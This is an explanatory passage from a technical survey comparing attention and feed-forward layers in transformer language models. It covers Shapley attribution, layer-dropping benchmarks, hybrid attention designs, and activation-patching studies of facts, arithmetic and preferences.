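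The Shapley value is the only way to divide credit so that the shares always add up to the total, interchangeable components get equal shares, a component that never matters gets nothing, and a component's share of a summed score is the sum of its shares of the individual scores. Those conditions are a stipulation about how credit should work. The pair in series gets the same even split, so the shares can't distinguish two components that replace each other from two that need each other. The shares also don't reflect what each component did in the actual run. If B is inactive whenever A is working, A produced all of the 2 logits, but B still receives half the credit for what it would have done.

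The choice of unit also affects the result, even when the model stays the same. Suppose B is a feed-forward layer and A is an attention layer with two heads, and that either head or B could supply the 2 logits alone. If each layer is a unit, attention gets half the credit. If each head is a separate unit, the two heads and B get two thirds of a logit each, and attention's share rises to 67 percent.

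Researchers have applied Shapley values mainly to attention heads. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) puts an on/off gate on each head and scores a set of active heads by how much better the model does a task than with every head off. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) uses the same approach to find which heads matter for grammatical phenomena such as agreement. The feed-forward layers stay on throughout, so the values divide attention's contribution among the heads but don't measure the contribution of the feed-forward layers. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates Shapley values for layers instead of heads.

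Using Shapley values to divide credit between attention and feed-forward layers would require treating each layer of both kinds as a player. A model with 32 blocks has 64 such layers and about 18 billion billion possible subsets, so researchers would have to sample the orders in which layers are added. A larger problem is that a layer's share would depend heavily on how it behaves when most of the network is missing, and on whether zeros, averages or some other constant replace the missing outputs. Each position in the order is equally likely, so at least 32 of the other 63 layers are missing in half of the cases averaged into a layer's value.

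## Removing many layers at once and testing on benchmarks

The ablations described so far removed one component or a small group and measured the change in a logit or a probability. Engineers who want a faster model delete many whole layers, leave the others unchanged and run standard benchmarks. In the best-known of these experiments, removing many attention layers barely lowered scores, but removing the same number of feed-forward layers lowered them much more. This does not necessarily mean that attention matters less.

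### Scoring layers and deleting the lowest

He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, gave each layer an importance score based on how much it turns the residual stream. If $x$ is the stream on entry to the layer and $F$ is the layer, the score is

$$S = 1 - \cos\big(x,\; x + F(\mathrm{Norm}(x))\big)$$

They computed the scores on 256 passages of web text, deleted the lowest-scoring layers of one kind in a single step, and ran the benchmarks without retraining.

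If a layer's output is at right angles to the stream and $r$ times as long, the cosine is $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$, and the score is one minus that. An output a fifth as long as the stream has a score of about 0.02, and one as long as the stream has a score of 0.29. An output that points the same way as the stream gives a score of zero whatever its length. The score is another measure of size, so the benchmarks test whether layers that change the stream little also contribute little.

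The score is also an average over ordinary text. A layer that scores 0.3 at one position in a hundred and 0.01 everywhere else averages about 0.013, so it could be among the first removed, even if the high-scoring positions are where the model copies a number from a distant paragraph.

The table shows the average score on eight tests in which the model chooses between given answers.

| Model | Intact | Without 8 attention layers | Without 8 feed-forward layers |
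|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (32 blocks) | 70.3 | 69.8 | 53.4 |
| Llama-2-13B (40 blocks) | 68.2 | 68.1 | 61.9 |

Random guessing would average about 37.5. Mistral-7B therefore loses about half of its lead over guessing when eight feed-forward layers are removed, and Llama-2-13B loses about a fifth. Both models lose almost none of it when eight attention layers are removed instead.

The difference between removing attention layers and removing feed-forward layers varies by test. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, Mistral-7B falls from 83.2 to 33.6 without the feed-forward layers. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Llama-2-13B scores 54.5 whichever kind of layer is removed, compared with 55.1 intact.

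The result also depends on which attention layers are removed. On four of the tests, Mistral-7B averages 67.0 intact and 66.9 without the eight attention layers scored as least important. When He and colleagues removed eight attention layers at random, the average over five draws was 49.6, nearly as low as the 46.0 that results from removing the eight feed-forward layers scored as least important. The experiment shows that Mistral-7B can do without a particular set of attention layers on these tests, but not that a typical attention layer is dispensable.

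### Where the tolerance ends

Removing half of the attention layers has very different effects in different models.

| Model | Attention layers removed | Intact | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 20 of 40 | 68.2 | 64.9 |
| Llama-2-70B | 40 of 80 | 73.9 | 71.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 67.6 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 40 of 80 | 75.1 | 73.3 |

The Llama 3 averages cover four tests and the Llama 2 averages cover eight, so only the drops within a row are comparable. Removing eight attention layers does not affect Llama-3-8B's average (67.4), and removing twelve lowers it only slightly (65.8), but removing four more lowers it by more than ten points. The model's MMLU score falls from 65.5 to 38.2. With 20 layers removed, that score is 23.0, slightly below guessing. Llama-3-70B's average does not drop with up to 32 layers removed, and it drops by less than two points with 40 removed.

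Redundancy and self-repair could explain why the score stays flat at first as layers are removed, then drops suddenly. If several layers share a job, the score would collapse only once too few were left to do it. We can't tell from the flat start whether that job is important.

### Why attention layers score low

He and colleagues tracked the scores through the training of MAP-Neo-7B, a model with public checkpoints. Attention layers scored lower than feed-forward layers at every stage, and their scores changed much more slowly. The low-scoring layers were mostly in the deeper part of the network, apart from the last few layers. This fits Csordás and colleagues' finding that relative length drops halfway through Llama 3.1, most steeply for attention.

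The expanded version of the study, *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026), attributes the redundancy to three causes: sparse attention patterns, over-smoothed token vectors and small attention outputs. When attention is sparse, a head puts most of its weight on a few tokens and brings in little from the rest. When token vectors are over-smoothed, the vectors at different positions have become alike, so averaging over them adds little to each one. Small outputs lower the score directly. By contrast, removing feed-forward layers badly damages the model's ability to tell tokens apart.

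The 2026 version also reports the same redundancy in randomly initialized models. An untrained model has no skill to lose, so redundancy here can only mean that attention layers barely change the residual stream. Averaging alone could cause this, since the mean of 100 equally long, mutually perpendicular vectors is a tenth as long as each of them. The finding suggests that low scores come partly from the design of attention, so they are weak evidence that training has left these layers without a function.

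### Equal layer counts, unequal parameter counts

Removing eight feed-forward layers takes out much more of the model than removing eight attention layers. Mistral-7B has 7.1 billion parameters, not counting its output matrix. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing eight attention layers leaves 6.8 billion and removing eight feed-forward layers leaves 5.7 billion. Eight feed-forward layers hold about as many parameters as all 32 attention layers.

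Some pairs of removals in the 2024 results are closer in size. The parameter counts in the table are calculated from the layers' dimensions. The speeds are for 2,048 tokens of input and 2,048 of output.

| Model | Layers removed | Parameters removed | Points lost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 12 attention | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 1.40× |
| Mistral-7B | 4 feed-forward | 0.7 billion | 3.4 | 1.03× |
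| Llama-2-13B | 16 attention | 1.7 billion | 2.1 | 1.29× |
| Llama-2-13B | 8 feed-forward | 1.7 billion | 6.3 | 1.08× |
| Llama-2-70B | 40 attention | 6.0 billion | 2.4 | 1.48× |
| Llama-2-70B | 8 feed-forward | 5.6 billion | 1.4 | 1.05× |

When roughly equal amounts of attention and feed-forward layers are removed, removing attention still lowers benchmark scores less in Llama-2-13B. The two have nearly the same effect in Mistral-7B, and removing feed-forward layers does slightly less harm in Llama-2-70B. Much of the original difference in Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B therefore arises because their feed-forward layers are much larger than their attention layers.

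The right way of matching depends on the purpose. Comparing parameters makes sense for someone short of storage. Someone who wants faster generation has good reason to remove attention layers, because each one stores and rereads the keys and values of all earlier tokens.

### Removing the last layers of Llama 2

In *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024), Tyukin, Dovonon and colleagues used a simpler rule for Llama 2, removing the last layers of one kind without scoring them. They averaged results over four tests, including MMLU.

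| Model | Test | Intact | Without the last third of attention layers | Without the last third of feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Average | 54.3 | 52.5 | 43.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | MMLU | 46.6 | 39.4 | 43.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | Average | 58.5 | 56.8 | 48.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | MMLU | 55.4 | 51.3 | 53.4 |

The averages agree with those of He and colleagues, but on MMLU both models score lower without the attention layers than without the feed-forward layers. HellaSwag accounts for much of the difference in the averages. The 7B model's HellaSwag score falls by 1.6 points without the attention layers and by 26.1 without the feed-forward layers.

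The reversal on MMLU is fragile. When Tyukin and colleagues kept the last layer and removed the ones before it, the 13B model scored 50.3 without the attention layers and 20.4 without the feed-forward layers. The final feed-forward layer alone can therefore determine which removal lowers the score more, perhaps because removing earlier layers gives it inputs unlike those in training.

### What the remaining attention layers do

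After some attention layers are deleted, the others can still retrieve information from the prompt. The method of He and colleagues mostly removes deeper layers first, so the remaining layers could have retrieved most of that information before the first deleted layer.

Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) blocked attention to some or all of the input from a chosen layer onwards, to find where a model stops needing it. The task was translation between English and French, with a few example translations in the prompt. In two 32-block Llama models, blocking attention to the instructions and examples did little harm from about layer 14 when translating into English, and from about layer 18 when translating into French. By then the models had apparently identified the task. Blocking attention to the whole input, including the sentence to be translated, did harm until much later, and the Llama models never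 quite matched their normal performance, so they still needed late attention to carry out the translation.

Retrieval from long documents may rely on even deeper layers. *AttentionRetriever* (2026) found that only certain attention layers focus accurately on the paragraphs relevant to a question, and that most of these layers are in the second half of the model. If they also have low scores on ordinary web text, pruning would remove them with little effect on a short test.

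Another way to test redundancy is to let some tokens skip a layer. In *ElastiFormer*, Liu, Sui and colleagues (2024) kept the original weights fixed and trained small routers to choose which heads, feed-forward units and tokens to use. Phi-3.5-mini matched its original loss on grade-school mathematics with 12 of 32 heads per layer, or with 56 percent of its feed-forward parameters. About a fifth of the tokens could skip the feed-forward layers, but almost none could skip attention.

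The two results about attention are compatible. A model may need only some of its heads, but those heads may need access to nearly every token. The routers also made the task harder than necessary, because each one received a single token and had no information about whether later tokens would depend on it. After Liu and colleagues added a few trainable parameters to the attention layers, a fifth of the tokens could skip those layers as well.

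### Longer prompts and document search

Most of the multiple-choice tests use short prompts and require little retrieval. In 2024, He and colleagues also ran a test with longer prompts, in which a Llama-2-7B model with an extended context window had to classify a new banking query after seeing between one and five examples of each of 77 query types. The prompts ranged from about 2,000 to 14,000 tokens, and the table shows the average accuracy over five prompt lengths.

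| Layers removed | Attention | Feed-forward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| 2 | 65.4 | 62.4 |
| 4 | 61.4 | 54.6 |
| 6 | 58.6 | 38.6 |
| 8 | 48.0 | 39.0 |

Removing attention layers still lowers the score less than removing feed-forward layers, but removing eight attention layers now lowers it by 17.6 points instead of a fraction of a point. The paper describes performance as maintained, which is true for two layers but not for eight. Each prompt length had only 100 test queries, and the short tests used different models, so the longer prompts may not explain the whole difference.

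In document search, the two kinds of layer reverse their order of importance. Lei, He and colleagues (2025), in *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers*, applied the same deletion method to E5-Mistral, a version of Mistral-7B that turns a text into one vector so that a search engine can match questions with documents. They also removed layers from the ordinary Mistral-7B and then trained it for search. The scores, averaged over 13 datasets, measure how well the models rank documents.

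| Layers removed | E5-Mistral, no retraining | Mistral-7B, trained after removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| 8 attention | 54.3 | 53.8 |
| 8 feed-forward | 57.2 | 55.9 |
| 16 attention | 2.7 | 53.7 |
| 16 feed-forward | 24.7 | 55.3 |

The task plausibly explains this. The vector at one position has to represent the entire text, and only attention can bring that information together, whereas a next-token prediction can often rely on nearby words. The same architecture, with layers chosen in the same way, can therefore depend more on attention for one task and more on feed-forward layers for another.

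As the last column shows, E5-Mistral is almost useless with 16 attention layers removed, but a model trained after the same removal comes within 2.4 points of the full one. Deletion therefore measures how much a finished model relies on its layers, not how many it needs, since training can spread the same work over fewer layers.

### Generating an answer

Multiple-choice tests also spare the model from writing anything. *Demystifying When Pruning Works* gave Mistral-7B-Instruct both kinds of test, with the following results.

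| Test | Intact | Without 8 attention layers | Without 8 feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five multiple-choice tests, average | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 16.3 | 9.6 | 2.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 13.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 4.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

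The model without eight attention layers does slightly better than the intact model at choosing answers, but its average score is about two fifths lower when it has to write them. Removing feed-forward layers is again worse. Scores of zero are hard to interpret because a model that can no longer write coherent text fails every test that requires written answers, whatever knowledge remains.

Part of the explanation is mathematical. If removing layers changes the logits by $\Delta z$, the resulting shift in the probabilities, measured by KL divergence, is approximately

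$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p}(\Delta z)}{2T^2}$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities before and after the removal, $T$ is the sampling temperature, and the variance gives more weight to likely tokens. Uneven changes among the likely tokens can alter the next word. A multiple-choice test compares only a few candidates, often unlikely ones whose order barely changes. In free writing, the altered words also become part of the model's input at every later step, so errors build up.

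Removing layers can damage a model's arithmetic even when errors have no chance to accumulate. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed single blocks from Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on the first token of the answer to sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, so there was no earlier output to contain mistakes. Accuracy still dropped substantially for some blocks near the middle. After removing a larger set of blocks, they retrained the model on the intact version's solutions to GSM8K problems. Its score rose from 0.9 to 51.5 percent, compared with 79.3 percent for the intact model. These results show that a model can score well on multiple-choice tests even when a specific skill is damaged. They don't show how much of the damage came from losing attention layers and how much from losing feed-forward layers, because the researchers removed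 whole blocks.

*The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) finds the same discrepancy on individual questions. The researchers took questions that a model could answer both with and without a list of options. After pruning, the model often failed to produce the answer on its own but still picked it from the list. The average multiple-choice score is therefore a poor guide to whether a pruned model can still answer questions without being shown options.

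### Hybrid models with few attention layers

Hybrid models offer a different test because they are designed with fewer attention layers from the start. Most blocks instead use a recurrent or linear-attention layer, which keeps a fixed-size summary of the text so far. Only the remaining attention layers can access every earlier token separately. The replacement layers still combine information from different positions, so a hybrid's success doesn't show that a model can work without doing this.

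*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) varied the ratio of full to linear attention layers. This affected recall but hardly changed general language modelling, so testing only ordinary text prediction would have revealed almost nothing about what the attention layers were doing. On RULER, a set of long-context tests, models without full attention scored about 0.1 to 0.35, compared with 0.42 for models that used it throughout. With one full attention layer for every three linear ones, most designs came close to 0.42 or exceeded it.

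Full attention in a quarter of the layers can be enough for simple retrieval at much greater lengths. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) converted Qwen2.5-3B into a hybrid with 25 percent full attention layers and trained it to imitate the original. The hybrid found a sentence hidden in filler text with almost perfect accuracy at lengths up to 65,536 tokens.

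Harder tasks may need more attention layers. The Chinese AI company MiniMax built an earlier model as a hybrid that looked as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time. MiniMax's *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* reports that clear weaknesses in multi-step reasoning appeared at larger scale, and the company returned to full attention. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports that a related design, in which some layers see only a window of recent text, scored 72.0 on a 128,000-token word-extraction task, compared with 90.0 for full attention. Both results are a developer's accounts of its own models, and the second concerns narrower attention, not fewer attention layers.

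Removing layers from trained hybrid models shows what each type of layer contributes. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) removed attention from RecurrentGemma and Jamba models, and retrieval accuracy fell to zero. Keeping just 15 percent of the heads preserved near-perfect retrieval and 84 percent of MMLU performance. Retrieval therefore required attention but not most of the heads, so removing only the redundant heads would have made attention look unimportant.

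Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval depends exclusively on attention, but later work contradicts the claim of exclusivity. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that removing the earliest linear-attention layer cut retrieval accuracy to 0.05 or less, even with every full attention layer still in place. Removing such an early layer could disrupt almost anything, but transplanting a recurrent state from another prompt also redirected retrieval, which suggests a more specific role.

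*The Key Handoff* (2026) describes a similar division of labour in questions that take two steps. To say where a ball is, a model may first have to work out that Alice has it and then look up where Alice is. In four hybrid models, recurrent layers carried "Alice" forward to an attention layer, where a few heads relied on it to look up the place.

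## Swapping activations between prompts on facts, arithmetic and choices

Deleting layers shows how much a model's performance depends on them, while activation patching more narrowly identifies the components that carry the difference between two similar prompts. When a model answers the prompts differently, researchers copy one component's output from the run on one prompt into the run on the other and measure how far the answer moves.

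### One pair of prompts, step by step

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used pairs of this kind in Qwen3-4B, which has 36 blocks. In one pair, the first prompt gives the goal "to cook a warm dinner for the family" and the second "to become a top chef in the city". Both then ask whether the goal is short-term or long-term, and the model answers *short* to the first and *long* to the second. The prompts differ only in the goal and have the same number of tokens, so every position in one has a counterpart in the other.

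To patch the attention layer in block 24 at the last position, one would:

1. Run the model on the dinner prompt and save the layer's output at that position.
2. Run it on the chef prompt and record the lead of *short* over *long*, in logits.
3. Run the chef prompt again with the saved output in place of the layer's own, and let everything after it recompute.

If $D$ is the lead of *short* over *long*, the score is the fraction of the difference between the prompts that the patch restores:

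$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{chef}}}{D_{\text{dinner}} - D_{\text{chef}}}$$

Say the lead is 4 on the dinner prompt and −4 on the chef prompt, and the patch changes −4 to −1.6. The recovery is then 2.4 / 8 = 0.3. The model still answers *long*, but the patch has moved it 30 percent of the way towards *short*.

A layer that does the same thing on both prompts scores zero, however much the model depends on it. For example, an attention head may use the question to prepare the model to answer *short* or *long*. Deleting that head could ruin both answers, but swapping its output between the prompts would change nothing, because the question is the same in both.

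One can also patch in the opposite direction, copying an output from the chef run into the dinner run to see how much of the right answer is lost. This is resample ablation with a closely matched prompt. The two directions can give opposite results, for example when the answer depends on two components that work side by side.

| How the components combine | Restored by patching in one correct output | Lost by patching in one wrong output |
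|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 100% | 0% |
| Both are necessary | 0% | 100% |

Patching scores aren't shares of a total either, because they can add up to more than 100 percent. In the toy model with two coordinates, the feed-forward layer responds to what attention writes, so on a second prompt where attention writes nothing, the feed-forward layer also writes nothing. Copying in the attention output from the first prompt restores the whole difference, because the feed-forward layer then responds as it did on that prompt. Copying in only the feed-forward output also restores the whole difference, so each layer scores 100 percent.

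### Facts: the subject's position and the last position

The best-known use of activation patching is on factual recall. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL could complete correctly, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They ran each prompt again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens (here *Space Needle*), rather than using a different prompt. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. They then restored outputs from the original run in the noisy run and measured how much the probability recovered.

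Restoring one attention or feed-forward layer had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers of the same kind at a time. At the last token of the subject, feed-forward layers raised the probability by up to 6.6 percentage points and attention layers by only 1.6. At the last word of the prompt, attention layers had the larger effect, raising the probability by up to 8.0 points, to 16.5 percent. The feed-forward peak was centred on about block 17 of 48, and the attention peak on about block 32.

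The paper emphasizes the feed-forward layers, but attention at the last word had the larger peak in these averages. If one picks the best position and depth separately for each statement, feed-forward layers raise the probability more, to 23.6 percent on average, compared with 19.4 percent for attention layers. One likely reason is that the most important feed-forward layers aren't always at the subject's last token, so an average taken there misses some cases. For example, the model relied on *Mitsubishi* and hardly at all on *Electric* to recall where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters.

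Meng and colleagues also tested whether the model needs the feed-forward layers to process the subject. They restored the whole residual stream at one depth but kept that token's later feed-forward outputs at their noisy values. Restoring the stream in the lowest blocks then no longer helped, while restoring it deeper in the model worked about as well as before. Keeping the attention outputs at their noisy values had no similar effect. This is stronger evidence than the 6.6 points alone, because it shows that an intact early representation of the subject is of little use until the middle feed-forward layers have processed it.

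According to *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), feed-forward layers in the early and middle blocks first add information about the subject at the subject's position. Attention heads at the last position then extract the requested attribute. On this account, recalling a fact takes both kinds of layer, so it makes little sense to ask which of them recalls it.

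The balance between attention and feed-forward layers also varies between models. Meng and colleagues saw more effect from attention at the subject's last token in the first blocks of GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early feed-forward layers matter for recall in GPT-based models, but reports that factual associations are more concentrated in attention in Qwen-based models. Results from GPT-2 therefore don't reliably show where newer models store facts.

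### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues followed up the patching with an editing method called ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing. It treats the second weight matrix $W$ of a feed-forward layer as a memory that maps keys to values. The key $k_*$ is the pattern of unit activations at the subject's last token, averaged over several texts that end with the subject. The value $v_*$ is a vector that would make the model give a new answer, such as *Paris* for the Space Needle, and ROME finds it by optimization. The edited matrix is

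$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C$ records how keys vary over Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, and the factor $C^{-1}$ keeps the disturbance to other keys small. On 10,000 test statements, edits to one feed-forward layer of GPT-2 XL produced the wanted answer 99.8 percent of the time.

This looked like confirmation that the middle feed-forward layers store facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the two kinds of evidence agree for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, patched its feed-forward layers as Meng and colleagues had done, and edited each fact at nine different depths. If $p$ is the probability of the new answer, they measured the success of an edit by

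$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Patching effects barely predicted where edits would succeed, though they should if a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing GPT-J, the correlation between patching effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other depths it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success, and adding the patching results raised this to 94.8 percent.

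Part of this may be a ceiling effect. The average rewrite score was above 96 percent at every depth except the last block, which left little variation for patching to explain. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other measures of success and with four other editing tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across the tasks and editing methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average, and patching added at most 3.2 percentage points. The link was strongest when the edit had to produce the right answer from the noisy prompt, the task most like the patching experiment. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the patching results.

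Hase and colleagues suggest that patching shows where information about a fact is present during a run, while editing shows where a change can override it. They don't conclude that the patching results are wrong. Many layers might be able to store a given fact, even if only some of them do. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward layers could hold a given fact equally well. If so, a successful edit to one of these layers is no evidence that the fact was there before. Patching was a better guide to which token to edit than to which layer, since ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than at other tokens.

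Later results fit this distinction. Oskin's edit to a spare feed-forward unit, described at the start, worked even though no fact was stored there. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tried to make their model favour long-term options by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream. This worked best at layer 22 and much less well from layer 23 onwards, although patching had its largest effect on the model's choices in layer 24.

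### Three-digit addition

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) studied arithmetic using causal mediation analysis, the framework Meng and colleagues had used for facts. Stolfo and colleagues describe their work as the first to connect the study of models' internal mechanisms with mathematical reasoning.

*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) shows more exactly when the two kinds of layer matter. Llama-3-8B, which has 32 blocks, completed prompts such as "Calculate: 120+303 =" and was right about 99 percent of the time. Its vocabulary has a single token for every number up to 1,000, so one prediction gives the whole sum. Yan ran the model on two such prompts and copied the residual stream from the first run into the second, either at the last position only or at every position except the last. The table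 shows how often the model then gave the first prompt's sum in the second run.

| Where Yan copied the stream | Last position only | All other positions |
|---|---|---|
| After block 16 or earlier | 0% | about 99% |
| After block 17 or later | 100% | about 0% |

Copying the activation at the last position never transfers the answer up to block 16, but always does at block 17. The information that determines the sum therefore seems to reach the last position in a usable form within a single block, and only attention can move it there.

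Yan also set the attention outputs to zero at every position, from a chosen block to the end of the model. On sums the intact model got right, removing attention from block 17 onwards lowered accuracy to about 0 percent, while removing it from block 18 onwards left accuracy at 99.9 percent or higher. Yan describes attention as dispensable from layer 17, but in these results it is dispensable only from block 18. The results are consistent with the copying experiment, because if the information arrives in block 17, the model needs attention in that block but not in later ones.

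Yan concludes that feed-forward layers do most of the computation after this point. With attention set to zero, only they can still change the stream, so they are enough to finish the calculation from block 18 on. But Yan never removed the feed-forward layers, and the stream might already hold the sum in a form the readout could use. In that case, the last 15 feed-forward layers would contribute little to the calculation.

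Some indirect evidence suggests that the late blocks keep reorganizing the answer. Yan found directions in the stream that represent particular digits. Subtracting the direction for a 2 in the tens place and adding the one for a 5 can change an answer of 423 to 453. The direction for a given sum of the ones digits depends on the tens digits, and more so in later blocks. Across different tens digits, the average cosine between these directions falls from 0.94 after block 17 to 0.41 after block 28. This doesn't establish which kind of layer reorganizes the answer or whether the prediction needs it.

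The experiment also doesn't show where the model adds the numbers. Copying the earlier positions would transfer the other prompt's sum whether those positions held the two numbers or their sum. The clean boundary may also depend on the answer being a single token, because a model that writes a sum digit by digit has to attend to the question and its own earlier digits at every step.

### Judging goals and choosing investments

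In the task with the dinner and the chef, Rios-Sialer and colleagues patched one layer at a time at the last position, using 160 pairs that the model classified correctly. The strongest attention layer, in block 24 (counting from 0), restored 0.308 of the difference between the prompts, and the strongest feed-forward layer, in block 27, restored 0.131. Both kinds of layer mostly raised the right answer's score and did less to lower the wrong one's, so attention layers did not specialise in the first and feed-forward layers in the second.

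Patching a layer at all 34 positions at once changes the comparison. Attention in block 24 still has the largest effect of any attention layer, but the strongest feed-forward effects are now mostly in blocks 8 to 11 and 18. Most of these layers are much earlier than the ones that stood out at the last position. They probably process the words of the goal at those words' own positions, and later attention layers move the result to the end of the prompt, much as in factual recall. Attention's lead of more than two to one therefore applies only to the last position.

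This task tests how the model classifies a goal. To study preferences instead, Rios-Sialer and colleagues had the model choose between investments, such as 20,000 dollars in six months or 500,000 dollars in ten years. Most prompts also gave a time horizon, such as eight months. They swapped the activations of whole layers at all positions between the prompts in each of 71 pairs, in both directions.

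| Layer | Approximate effect on the choice |
|---|---|
| Attention, block 24 | 0.56 |
| Attention, block 21 | 0.31 |
| Feed-forward, block 35 | 0.27 |
| Feed-forward, block 31 | 0.24 |

Attention has the largest effect here too, but apart from block 24 the two kinds of layer are close.

For the leading attention layers, patching in the wrong output did more damage than patching in the right output repaired. This fits better with a prediction that requires several layers together than with redundancy, the interpretation Rios-Sialer and colleagues give. Redundancy should produce the opposite result because a backup would limit the damage, as in the row of the earlier table where either component is enough.

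The late feed-forward effects were strong in the 57 pairs where both prompts gave a time horizon. In the 10 pairs where neither did, only attention in blocks 21 and 22 had a clear effect. Blocks 31 and 35 may therefore process the stated horizon rather than represent a preference, though ten pairs are too few to settle this.

A pair can also differ in ways the researchers didn't intend. In nearly half of the goal pairs, the long-term goal was about a career or mastering a skill, and words such as *top* and *master* were more common in long-term goals than in short-term ones. A layer that responds to words about achievement could score well without representing time. The investment prompts have a similar problem with the order of the options. In a separate test with horizons of one to five years, the model chose an option that couldn't pay out soon enough about half the time, mostly because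 of that order. The layers may therefore partly carry a tendency to choose the first or second option.

### When the context contradicts the model's memory

Most patching studies score each layer separately. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, separated the effect attention has through later feed-forward layers from its other effects. They gave models that accept both text and images false statements about familiar things, such as a text that places the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo. They then asked where the building was, in a question that either named it or included a picture of it. They used only cases in which the model could recognize the picture and knew the true answer.

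Models often answered from the text when the question used a name and from memory when it used a picture. Gemma-3-12B gave the remembered country for 2 percent of named buildings and 83 percent of pictured ones. The gap was smaller or absent for some other kinds of fact, such as birth years.

Paraselli and colleagues first removed feed-forward outputs at the positions of the building's name or picture, five blocks at a time, in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Ministral-3-8B. When the question used a picture, removing early or middle layers pushed the models towards the answer in the text, so those layers had been supplying the remembered answer. When it used the name, removing them had much less effect.

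There are two possible explanations. The feed-forward layers might retrieve less from a name than from a picture, or attention to the false statement might stop them from retrieving the fact. To distinguish between them, the researchers prevented the tokens of the name or picture from attending to the false statement, from the first block up to a chosen depth. They ran two versions of this test.

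| Run | Attention from the name to the statement | Feed-forward outputs at the name |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | On | Normal |
| Masked | Off | Recomputed |
| Masked, with outputs restored | Off | Copied from the normal run |

In the masked run, attention can't affect the answer directly or through the feed-forward layers. In the run with restored outputs, attention is still masked, but the feed-forward layers produce the outputs they would have produced without the mask, so only attention's other effects are missing. The difference between the two runs measures attention's effect through the feed-forward layers.

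With names, masking attention moved all three models strongly towards the remembered answer, and restoring the feed-forward outputs undid most of the shift, so attention had acted mainly by changing those outputs. With pictures, masking had only a small effect, and restoring the outputs made little further difference. Agarwal and colleagues' study of wrong signs did not include this control.

The restored outputs could also contain information about the false answer, because the feed-forward layers produced them after attention had processed the statement. Restoring them might then add *Tokyo* instead of suppressing *Paris*. The removal experiment makes this less likely. If the feed-forward layers had added *Tokyo*, removing them should have moved the model towards *Paris*, but with names, removing them had little effect. Together, the experiments support the view that attention suppresses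 recall.

Timing seems to explain why pictures differ from names. The model takes more blocks to identify what a picture shows, and by then the feed-forward layers that recall facts have already run. When Paraselli and colleagues copied the picture's representation from a late layer into the first, making it available from the start, the rate of remembered answers fell to nearly the level for names. Gemma-3-27B gave the remembered country for 4 percent of named buildings and 3 percent of pictured ones, and attention suppressed recall in both conditions.

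These results also qualify the claim that Qwen models recall facts mainly through attention. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, early feed-forward layers clearly promoted the remembered answer when the question used a picture. When the question used a name and came with a conflicting text, the same kind of test would have found little feed-forward contribution, because attention had already suppressed it.

### How the pair of prompts affects the result

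| Task and model | Token position | Depth | Larger contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, GPT-2 XL | Subject's last token | Around block 17 of 48 | Feed-forward |
| Facts, GPT-2 XL | Last word of the prompt | Around block 32 of 48 | Attention |
| Addition, Llama-3-8B | Last position | Block 17 of 32 | Attention |
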